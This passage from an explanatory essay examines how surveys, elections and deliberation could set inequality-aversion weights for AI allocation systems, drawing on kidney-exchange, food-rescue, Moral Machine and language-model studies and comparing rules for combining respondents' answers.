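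The weights also apply to kinds of people, regardless of their wellbeing or income, so α can't be derived from them. The researchers decided which kinds to include, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that using gender and profession to decide who lives is contentious, and that the dilemmas include no probabilities or degrees of injury.

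*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects instead that one of the website's creators had described its purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two colleagues co-authored the proposal to automate decisions with its data. Stating a preference in a thought experiment, as visitors had done, is not the same as agreeing to write a rule for cars. Noothigattu and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and tested it on dilemmas from the website. They intended it only for cases that technical solutions and legal rules had all failed to settle.

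### Kidney priorities from online workers

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's answers to choose among them.

The kidney surveys ran in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. First, 100 workers each named four characteristics that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was named most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and whether they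 had had skin cancer. Each worker judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients.

| Patient | How often chosen | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
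| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A simpler version of the model gives each characteristic a single multiplier: about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for past cancer. (The published table lists this version's scores in the wrong rows. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer should have 0.13 × 0.29, or 0.038, which the table gives to a healthy 70-year-old.)

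These scores measure how widely people agree, so they aren't value weights. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. If every respondent preferred the young patient, even slightly, the young patient's score would be infinitely larger than the old patient's.

Freedman and colleagues limited the scores' influence by using them only to break ties. Their survey never asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so they always chose the larger number of transplants. They also tested how much the exact scores mattered by replacing them with almost equal ones in the same order: 1 for the first patient in the table, 0.999 for the second, and so on down to 0.993.

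Replacing the scores can in principle change a decision. Suppose one set of swaps treats the first and last patients in the table, while another treats two patients like the second. The first set has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second set has the higher total under the replacement scores (1.998 to 1.993). Yet in simulations of five years of daily matching, the two versions treated almost the same proportions of each kind of patient. When a system uses the weights only to break ties, large errors in them can therefore have little effect on who is treated, as long as the survey gets the order right.

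The order itself substantially changed who got a match. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the priorities, but with them, the highest-priority type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-priority type. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had enough opportunities to match that priority hardly mattered.

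Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and respondents to get expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addressed disagreement about priorities, using survey data from the Duke University team and another simulated exchange.

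### Food donations and the people who handle them

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Sending food where people need it most may mean a longer drive. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff on a rule for deciding which organisation gets each donation. Procaccia (2026), a member of the team, said in a lecture that six donors, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and three employees took part.

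Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted the same kind of model to each person's answers as Noothigattu and colleagues had used for the Moral Machine. For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into one list of recommendations, whereas the earlier work averaged the weights. Many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues, their models predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Participants could also express their views as an explicit rule. Lee and colleagues warn that how a model is built may influence the beliefs it captures, just as the slider and the paper questionnaire produced different answers about health.

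Human dispatchers had given most donations to a small share of the organisations. The combined rule, applied to past donations, spread the food more evenly without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's managers made decisions. One participant called the result "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" trying to work it out alone.

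This is better evidence for asking people than the car or kidney projects provide, but it comes from a replay of old donations, and the participants' values may not have caused the more even spread. Human dispatchers may forget some organisations, and any rule applied to the whole list would correct that. A fairer test would compare the participants' rule with a simple rule that requires no public input, such as sending food to the organisation that has waited longest.

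Lee and colleagues designed the system to advise dispatchers, who would still make the final decision. Food Rescue Hero, the software that 412 Food Rescue now offers to other organisations, also leaves the decision to people. Ridge explains in *People Over Algorithms* that it suggests recipients based on several factors, including how long each has gone without a donation. Since the feature launched, deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled. Ridge doesn't connect the feature with WeBuildAI or mention any voting by participants' models.

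A related system went into service in April 2024 without a survey. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) describe the platform they built for an Indiana programme that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. The platform finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then picks whichever has received less food so far per person it serves, giving the worse-supplied of the two absolute priority.

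Mertzanidis and colleagues chose the rule for its provable guarantees. No driver has to travel more than three times the shortest route that passes a food bank, and the amounts delivered per person become nearly equal over many deliveries. They also prove that no rule with a stricter limit on driving can guarantee much fairness in every case. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled only 12% further than their best route on average. A designer gains little from a precise value weight when a simple rule comes this close to achieving both short drives and equal shares, and surveys matter more where every possible rule leaves somebody much worse off.

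### Rules chosen by the people in the game

In two experiments, researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to choose a rule instead of inferring one from their choices in individual cases. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), participants chose how an AI assistant should help a group whose members started from unequal positions. It could help the worst-off members or raise the group's total. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did.

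Dislike of risk may again be a reason, but Weidinger and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the choices. Participants behind the veil talked about fairness more often and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. However, because participants chose between two rules, their choice shows only whether their α is above or below a threshold, which depends on the game's pay-offs.

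In the other experiment, *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), players with unequal starting sums decided how much to put into a common fund. An AI system learned to share out the proceeds so that a majority would vote for its rule. The winning rule reduced the initial inequality but gave little to players who contributed little of what they had. The rule therefore depended on what people had done, which the isoelastic formula leaves out. The players' own payouts were at stake, but their votes recorded only which rule they preferred, not how strongly.

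### Language models and human respondents

Many people now ask language models such questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices about who should receive a kidney, taken from earlier surveys of people. The models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

On Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, every model matched the 289 human respondents on the top two and bottom two patients. The differences were in the middle of the list, where one characteristic has to outweigh another. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and sometimes preferred an old patient to a young one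 who drank heavily and had had cancer.

When patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. In the disputed cases from Boerstler and colleagues' repeated surveys, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. The models and the public agreed closely on easy cases, so a designer who checked a model only on those would have missed these differences.

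Each model's answers to the same choice also varied less than different people's answers did. Across 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the models that Dickerson and colleagues list. The researchers regard this consistency as a fault, because always giving the same answer hides the fact that reasonable people differ.

Whether a model should always give the majority's answer depends on what the model is used for. Suppose 83% of people would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. A model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person's choice 83% of the time. If it picked A only 83% of the time, to reflect the spread of opinion, it would match that person's choice 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Varying the answer makes sense for a model that stands in for a population in a survey. A model that advises on one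 patient could instead report that 17% of people disagree.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the choices, but the models rarely used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still less than people did. Changing the wording to "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

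Dickerson and colleagues then tried to correct four smaller models by training them on human decisions. They used 40 decisions from each of 132 people, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Qwen-3-14B did best, predicting 58% of the test decisions before training and 77% afterwards. With the coin flip as a third option, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a far simpler method trained only on these data, scored 78% without the coin flip and 64% with it, so a language model offered no clear advantage for this task.

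Accuracy of 77% may be close to the limit for a single model of a divided population, because one model can't match two people's answers when they answer the same question differently. The models failed more clearly at predicting when people would flip a coin. After training, they flipped coins roughly as often as people did, but more than 60% of their flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people had flipped.

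In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for value weights directly by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility to each outcome and calculated how many lives of one kind a model would trade for one of another. GPT-4o's choices implied different values for lives in different countries, with a life in the United States worth less than one in Pakistan. These exchange rates correspond to the fixed weights in the Moral Machine, although nobody chose or voted for them.

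To change these values, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to make the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias. A language model played the citizens, using profiles that matched census data, so no real citizen answered a question. The experiment shows that developers can move a model's trade-offs towards a chosen target, but it provides no evidence that the public wants that target.

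The kidney results are a reason to expect simulated citizens to differ from real ones. Dickerson and colleagues found that showing a model examples of one person's decisions was not enough for it to reproduce that person's preferences. If simulated citizens also disagree less than real ones, a simulated assembly will appear to reach agreement too easily. Researchers could check by asking real people a sample of the same questions before training anything on the simulated answers.

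### Public input at the laboratories

AI companies have consulted the public, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported asking about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its document on how its models should behave, and made some changes to the document.

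The first exercise collected opinions on rules and the second on responses, but neither asked participants how much benefit one person should give up so that another can gain. A participant who agrees that an AI system should treat people fairly may have an α of 0.2 or 3, and the insulation grant went to different houses under those two values. A company that wanted a value weight would have to add trade-off questions to its consultation.

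### What a setting for α does to a chatbot

A designer who did obtain an α could use it even in an ordinary chatbot. Park and colleagues tested their model of when to ask users a question on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The simulated chatbot has to work out which two kinds a user likes best. It can ask about each kind or guess, and a user's benefit is

10 − 0.3 × (questions asked) − (wrong guesses)

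Asking about all ten kinds gives everyone a benefit of 7. Asking about four gives a user 8.8 if every guess is right, but only 5.8 if three guesses are wrong. If half the users were in each position, the average would be 7.3, so a planner with an α of zero would ask four questions. Once α reached about 2, the planner would ask all ten, because the extra benefit to users with common tastes would no longer make up for the loss to the others.

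With the real rankings, the best number of questions was four when α was zero or small, nine when α was 5, and ten when α was 10. But more aversion to inequality doesn't always mean more questions. In Park and colleagues' theoretical model, each question reduces a user's benefit by as much as a correct guess adds, so asking about everything leaves every user with no net benefit. In that model, the best number can rise at first as α increases and then fall to zero.

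Park and colleagues chose the values of α themselves, so their experiment shows how α affects the chatbot's behavior but not which value users would want. An estimate of that value would depend heavily on the survey used. The 0.48 from the life-satisfaction ratings would probably keep the chatbot at four questions, and the 10.95 from the English health survey would make it ask all ten, although neither group of respondents was thinking about chatbots.

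## Whose answers to use and how to combine them

The α that a survey produces depends on its questions, who answers them, and how the answers are combined. A designer who wants the public's value weights has to decide whom to ask and how to turn thousands of conflicting answers into the one number the system will use. Respondents can't make either decision alone, because someone has to choose the respondents first.

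### What the public adds and what designers know

One argument for asking the public is legitimacy. People who have to live under a rule have a claim to a say in it, especially when thoughtful people disagree about what it should be. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* contrasts Germany, where treatment priorities mostly follow physicians' preferences, with Sweden, Israel and Great Britain, which involved the public in writing guidelines. It reports that public involvement led to greater acceptance of the decisions. Acceptance doesn't show that the weights were good, but it still matters because a service that people reject may not last long enough to help anyone.

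The public also knows things that designers may not, such as how much a mother who has to borrow a phone loses when she misses a health call. And asking the public is a check on designers' interests. A company that advertises the total benefit its system produces has a reason to set α to zero, because any higher value can only lower that total.

Designers and experts have advantages too. ARMMAN's staff knew that low-risk mothers had other resources to fall back on, which a member of the public might not know. A designer can apply one α to every decision, while respondents in the kidney surveys changed their answers from day to day. A regulator can also make a designer explain a weight and take responsibility for it, which isn't possible with 2,000 anonymous respondents.

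Being an expert on gains doesn't make someone an expert on weights, though. A surgeon knows better than most patients how many years a transplant is likely to add, but she didn't learn in her training how much a year for a 30-year-old should count relative to one for a 70-year-old. Experts could therefore estimate the gains and leave the weights to the public, which would settle much of the dispute. The designer would still be accountable, because she chooses the survey question and α depends on it.

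### Whether elites and experts answer differently

Whom to ask matters mainly if designers and the public would choose different weights. The best-known evidence that they might is a 2015 experiment by the economist Raymond Fisman and three colleagues, described in The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The researchers compared 208 students at Yale Law School, many of whom will go on to positions of power, with 309 Americans aged 40 or younger. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous person, and the researchers varied how much a participant had to give up for each dollar the other person received.

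The researchers called participants efficiency-focused if they spent a smaller share of their money on the other person when giving became more expensive, and equality-focused if they spent a larger share. Under the power formula, someone with an α of 1 spends the same share at any price, so efficiency-focused means an α below 1. Almost 80% of the law students were efficiency-focused, compared with just under 50% of the general sample. Berkeley undergraduates were in between, with roughly three efficiency-focused students for every two equality-focused ones, according to Boston University. The law students were also more selfish, although Democrats among them outnumbered Republicans by more than ten to one.

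*Are elites really less fair-minded?* challenges the comparison because the law students played interactive versions of the game, while the general sample played the standard version. When the critics used standard versions for both, they found no significant differences between the classes, and any differences were in the opposite direction. Their criticism concerns the claim that elites are less fair-minded, but the mismatch could also have affected the comparison of efficiency and equality.

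Another weakness of the Yale experiment is that participants' own money was at stake. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* They asked 271 MBA students at Cornell to divide $6 between two workers, one of whom had won it all, either by a coin flip or by completing more of a task, and compared the results with four representative US samples. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient, which here equals the gap between the two workers' payments as a share of the total.

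| How the winner won | MBA students | As a split of $6 | US samples | As a split of $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin flip | 0.43 | $4.29 and $1.71 | 0.29 | $3.87 and $2.13 |
| better performance | 0.61 | $4.83 and $1.17 | 0.57 | $4.71 and $1.29 |

The groups differ clearly when the winner was just lucky, but only slightly when the winner had performed better. Differences in α can't explain either gap, because moving money cost nothing in these choices, so anyone with an α above zero would split the $6 equally. People who left the winner with more were applying some idea of what winners deserve to keep, which the isoelastic formula leaves out.

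In another version, the loser received only 50 cents of each dollar that a student took from the winner. The Gini coefficient that the MBA students chose then rose by 0.21, while it barely changed in similar experiments with representative samples. Part of the students' increase is automatic. If a student takes $2 from a winner who has $6, the winner keeps $4 and the loser gets $2 if nothing leaks, a Gini of 0.33, but only $1 if half leaks, a Gini of 0.6. Since the Gini barely changed in the representative samples, the public must have taken more from the winner when transfers leaked. That fits the Finnish survey, in which the size of the leak hardly affected support for the transfer.

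Studies also suggest that health professionals weigh these trade-offs differently from the public. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study that asked both groups to rank principles for allocating kidneys. The public mostly put equity first, favouring patients who were sickest, had waited longest or were hardest to match. The professionals mostly put utility first, for example by giving the best organs to patients with the best predicted survival. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2007), in *Do NHS clinicians and members of the public share the same views*, asked 271 members of the UK public and 220 clinicians to trade total life expectancy against the gap between social classes, and the two groups' answers differed.

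Other evidence suggests more agreement. *What Drives Health-Care Spending Priorities?* says that earlier studies found reasonably uniform opinions among professionals and the public, with a few exceptions such as coronary bypass surgery, to which the public gave more weight. Guntermann and Lenz found a strong correlation between the political decisions and attitudes of elites and those of ordinary people. But two groups' answers can be strongly correlated even if one group's are consistently higher. If every expert's α were half that of a matching member of the public, the correlation would be perfect, but the two sets of weights would lead to different decisions.

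Law students, future managers and clinicians are also imperfect substitutes for the people who build AI systems. A company could cheaply check whether the difference matters in its own case by giving its staff the same trade-off questions as the public before it sets any weights.

### The general public and the people affected

People affected by a decision may disagree with the general public too. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* also cites a German interview study in which patients and their representatives gave priority to people with a higher predicted life expectancy, which is closer to the Australian professionals' view than to the Australian public's. The studies differ in country and method, so this is weak evidence that patients generally care less about equity than the public does, but it is a reason not to assume that the public's answers represent patients' views.

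The patients may have noticed which rule would favour them. Interviews with people already on a waiting list also leave out anyone who never got onto it, and those people might prefer a rule based on need.

When the affected people form groups with opposing interests, group size can decide the result. Suppose 30% of the mothers in a call service are at high risk, and every mother votes to give her own group priority. The low-risk mothers win 70 to 30, although they have less to gain from the calls. The result reflects the size of each group, not anyone's view of a fair trade-off. A survey of people outside the service would remove this bias, but they would know less about the calls and bear none of the consequences.

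A designer can ask the mothers what a call does for them and ask a wider public how to weigh one mother's gain against another's. This uses the mothers' knowledge without making them judges in their own case. But it also takes the most important decision away from them, and some may reasonably object to outsiders making it. The designer could meet that objection by asking the mothers to choose a rule before they know their own risk group, if the service could reach them early enough.

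### When participants care about the rule itself

Most allocation systems ask people only what they want for themselves. Shirali and colleagues point out that these questions don't let people express views on how unequal the result should be. In their model, each participant reports how much she values each item, how much she minds being behind others and how much she minds being ahead. The system subtracts the two dislikes from her benefit, then adds up everyone's scores with equal weight.

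Suppose Ann is far ahead of Ben. Each unit of the gap counts as a loss of 0.1 to her and 0.2 to him, so narrowing it by one unit is worth 0.3. An hour of help is worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Giving it to Ben instead of Ann lowers the total by 2 but leaves the gap 10 units smaller, which is worth 3, so Ben gets the hour. If the hour were worth 7 to Ann and 3 to Ben, giving it to Ben would lower the total by 4 and the smaller gap would still be worth 3, so Ann would get it.

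Suppose Ben falsely reports minding the gap by 0.4. Narrowing it by 10 is then worth 5 according to the reports, so he gets the second kind of hour as well. People can therefore misreport their aversion to inequality for the same reason they overstate their needs. The sum also gives more influence to people who report strong feelings, and it counts Ben's dislike of having less than Ann, which a designer might prefer to leave out.

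Shirali and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to charge each participant for the loss her answers cause the others. Answering honestly is then everyone's best strategy, provided people value money linearly. This could work in an auction, but not for mothers waiting for a free call.

The second remedy caps the aversion anyone may report and puts a simpler price on each item. With two participants, this limits how far either would want to misstate an item's value. The limit is rather loose, however. If the cap and a participant's true aversion are both 0.1, she may still gain by reporting as much as 2.25 times an item's true value.

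The benefits of asking can nevertheless be large. Adapting one of their examples, suppose there are 100 people and 100 items. Ann values every item at 1. Each of the others values a different item at 0.99 and the rest somewhat less. A system that maximises the total gives Ann everything, for a total of 100. With even a mild aversion to inequality, it can give each person one item, for a total of 99.01. The total falls by about 1%, 99 people get something instead of nothing, and Ann loses 99% of what she had. Most people would probably call this an improvement, but a designer who looked only at the total would not see how much Ann had lost.

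### Three respondents and five weights

Even honest answers from the right people have to be combined into one number. Suppose three respondents have αs of 0, 0.5 and 3, and the system is choosing between a person at 2 and a person at 8 on the life-satisfaction scale. The ratio of the two levels is 4, so relative to the person at 8, the respondents would weight the person at 2 by 4^0 = 1, 4^0.5 = 2 and 4^3 = 64.

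| How the designer combines the answers | Weight on the person at 2, relative to the person at 8 |
|---|---|
| take the median | 2 |
| average the αs, then calculate the weight | 5.0 |
| average the weights on the person at 2, counting the person at 8 as 1 | 22.3 |
| average the weights on the person at 8, counting the person at 2 as 1 | 2.0 |
| let each respondent divide one unit of weight between the two people | 2.5 |

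The third and fourth rows are ordinary averages of the same answers and differ only in which person counts as 1. If the person at 2 counts as 1, the person at 8 has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.016. These average 0.505, which makes the person at 2 worth 1.98 times as much. The designer can't determine from the respondents' answers which person should count as 1, yet one result is 11 times the other.

For the last row, the three respondents give 1/2, 2/3 and 64/65 of their unit to the person at 2. The average share is 0.717, which leaves 0.283 for the person at 8.

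Suppose the person at 8 would gain three times as much from the system's help as the person at 2. With the same three respondents, the system helps the person at 8 if the designer uses the median α, and the person at 2 if the designer uses the average. A company could therefore choose whichever method suited it and still truthfully say that its weights came from the public, so it should commit to a method before it sees the answers.

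### What each rule does to minorities

The median gives the same result whether the designer uses αs or weights, and whichever person's weight she sets to 1. It also matches a majority vote on every choice between the two people. For example, two of the three respondents would help the person at 8 when that person's gain is three times the other's, and so would the median respondent. Respondents also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the third respondent claimed a weight of 1,000 instead of 64, the median would stay at 2, while the average weight would jump from 22 to 334.

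The same property means that the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents choose a weight of 1 and 49 choose 64. The median is 1, as if all 100 had agreed. If two people switch from 1 to 64, the median becomes 64. A system using the median would apply one group's weight to thousands of decisions, then switch to the other group's after a new survey recorded those two changes.

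Dividing a unit of weight gives each respondent equal influence over the result and avoids the jump. With the same 100 people, the combined weight is 2.8 before the two change their minds and 3.0 afterwards. A respondent with an infinite α can put her whole unit on the worse-off person but can't determine the result for everyone else. The drawback is that none of the 100 respondents chose a weight of about 3.

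In *Who should receive treatment?*, Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018) matched 261 Dutch adults to three views of health care: that everyone has an equal right to it, that there should be limits to it, or that it should be effective and efficient. If people hold separate principles like these, an average of their answers may follow none of them.

A service that makes many similar decisions could divide them among respondents instead of combining the respondents' weights. If ARMMAN had three respondents and 71 calls a week, it could use each respondent's α to allocate about 24 calls. Every respondent's view would have some effect on who gets help. But two mothers in the same position could be treated differently because different respondents' weights applied to them, which would be hard to explain to the mother who wasn't called. In the UK experiment with sliders, 5% of participants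 favoured the richest person, and this method would give them 5% of the decisions.

Deliberation is another option. The health adviser NICE held a three-day meeting of its Citizens Council, a panel of lay people, to consider two strategies. One would improve the whole population's health, even at the risk of widening the gap between social groups. The other would concentrate on the most disadvantaged people, even if this had only a modest effect on overall health. NICE later commissioned another public dialogue on health inequalities through the NICE Listens programme.

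In a discussion, one member of a minority can change many minds with a good argument, which can't happen when answers are simply averaged. But small panels can easily leave minorities out. A group that makes up 3% of the population would have about one seat on a panel of 30, and its member might find it hard to speak against the other 29. The question for the Citizens Council also contained no quantities, so even a unanimous answer could not have produced an α. If NICE had asked trade-off questions instead, it would still have had to choose how to combine the members' answers.

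### Objections to taking weights from opinion

A view isn't right just because many people hold it, however carefully a designer combines their answers. If most people in a country thought that a migrant's pain mattered less than a citizen's, a good survey would show this, and a system built on the survey would give migrants' pain less weight.

Defenders of surveys can reply that the designer's own opinion has no better claim to be right, and that the public's answers are a fair way to settle a disagreement even if they aren't the moral truth. This reply is convincing when the choice is between an α of 0.5 and an α of 1, since careful people could defend either, but much less so when the answers come from prejudice or from misreading the question. A survey also lacks much of what gives an election its authority. Respondents may not know that their answers will govern anyone, they hear no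 campaign, and they can't vote to change the result later.

A related objection is that some weights should be ruled out whatever people say, such as lower weights for people of a certain race or for disabled people. The isoelastic formula seems to avoid this problem because its weights depend only on a person's level, but the problem can return through how the designer measures that level.

Suppose two 40-year-old patients would each gain ten years of life from a treatment. One has been disabled since birth, and analysts rate each year of her life at 0.7 of a year in full health. She has had 28 quality-adjusted years and would gain 7, while the other patient has had 40 and would gain 10. At α = 0 the system treats the patient without a disability. At α = 1 the two claims are equal, because treatment would raise each patient's total by a quarter. Above 1 the system treats the disabled patient.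 Whether her disability counts against her therefore depends on α, which comes from a survey about inequality that did not mention disability.

A designer can prevent this by setting limits first and asking the public only about what remains. Here the limit would be to count a year of life the same for both patients. Writing the limits gives some power back to designers, unless they take the limits from anti-discrimination law, which is at least public and open to challenge in court.

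Past conduct is harder to classify. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* notes that people consider merit as well as need and efficiency when they set medical priorities. Many would count heavy drinking against a patient who needs a transplant, and they may have a reason for this that they would not have for counting race. Others think a doctor should never judge how a patient became ill. Researchers could first ask the public whether conduct should count at all, and then how much, as Freedman and colleagues did with kidney patients. But a majority in favour of counting it would not answer a patient's objection that her drinking was also an illness.

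### Present answers or answers after reflection

A person may also want a system to follow the answers she would give after more thought, or those that a good public debate would reach, rather than her present ones. In a 2022 survey, about 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on moral questions and then on ways of settling moral disagreements. They disagreed strongly on the moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

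Respondents disagreed much less about procedures. The survey listed seven possible sources of a good social policy: a democratic government, a team of world-class experts, maximising happiness, the consent of most people, the agreement of friends and family, long thought, and a debate between well-intentioned experts. On average, respondents approved of all seven. They approved more when they imagined a future society of well-educated people who were cleverer than anyone today and wanted the best solution.

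Respondents then imagined that this society had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. Their approval of the procedures fell, but on average they still approved of six of the seven. The exception was the agreement of friends and family. This suggests that people who would never agree on a value weight might still agree on how to choose one.

There are good reasons to treat this approval with caution. People tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and respondents could approve of all seven procedures because they did not have to choose between them. Most respondents also expected each procedure to move opinion towards their own view. Those who held this expectation more strongly also tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. The sample was not nationally representative, and the questions mentioned neither AI nor trade-offs between one person's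 gain and another's.

Even if people do prefer reflection, nobody can consult the imaginary society. A designer who claims to know what it would decide is presenting her own judgement as the public's. She can only use modest substitutes, such as the video that changed many people's answers about health, and each substitute may sway people in its own way. The seven procedures could also produce different weights, and someone would then have to choose between them.

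It is also easier to approve of a procedure in the abstract than to accept its result. A designer could test whether people accept the result by holding a deliberation, calculating the α it produces, and showing people who did not take part which households or patients would lose help under that α. If those who disagree with the α would still let the system use it, their willingness would be much better evidence of consent than approval of an imaginary future.
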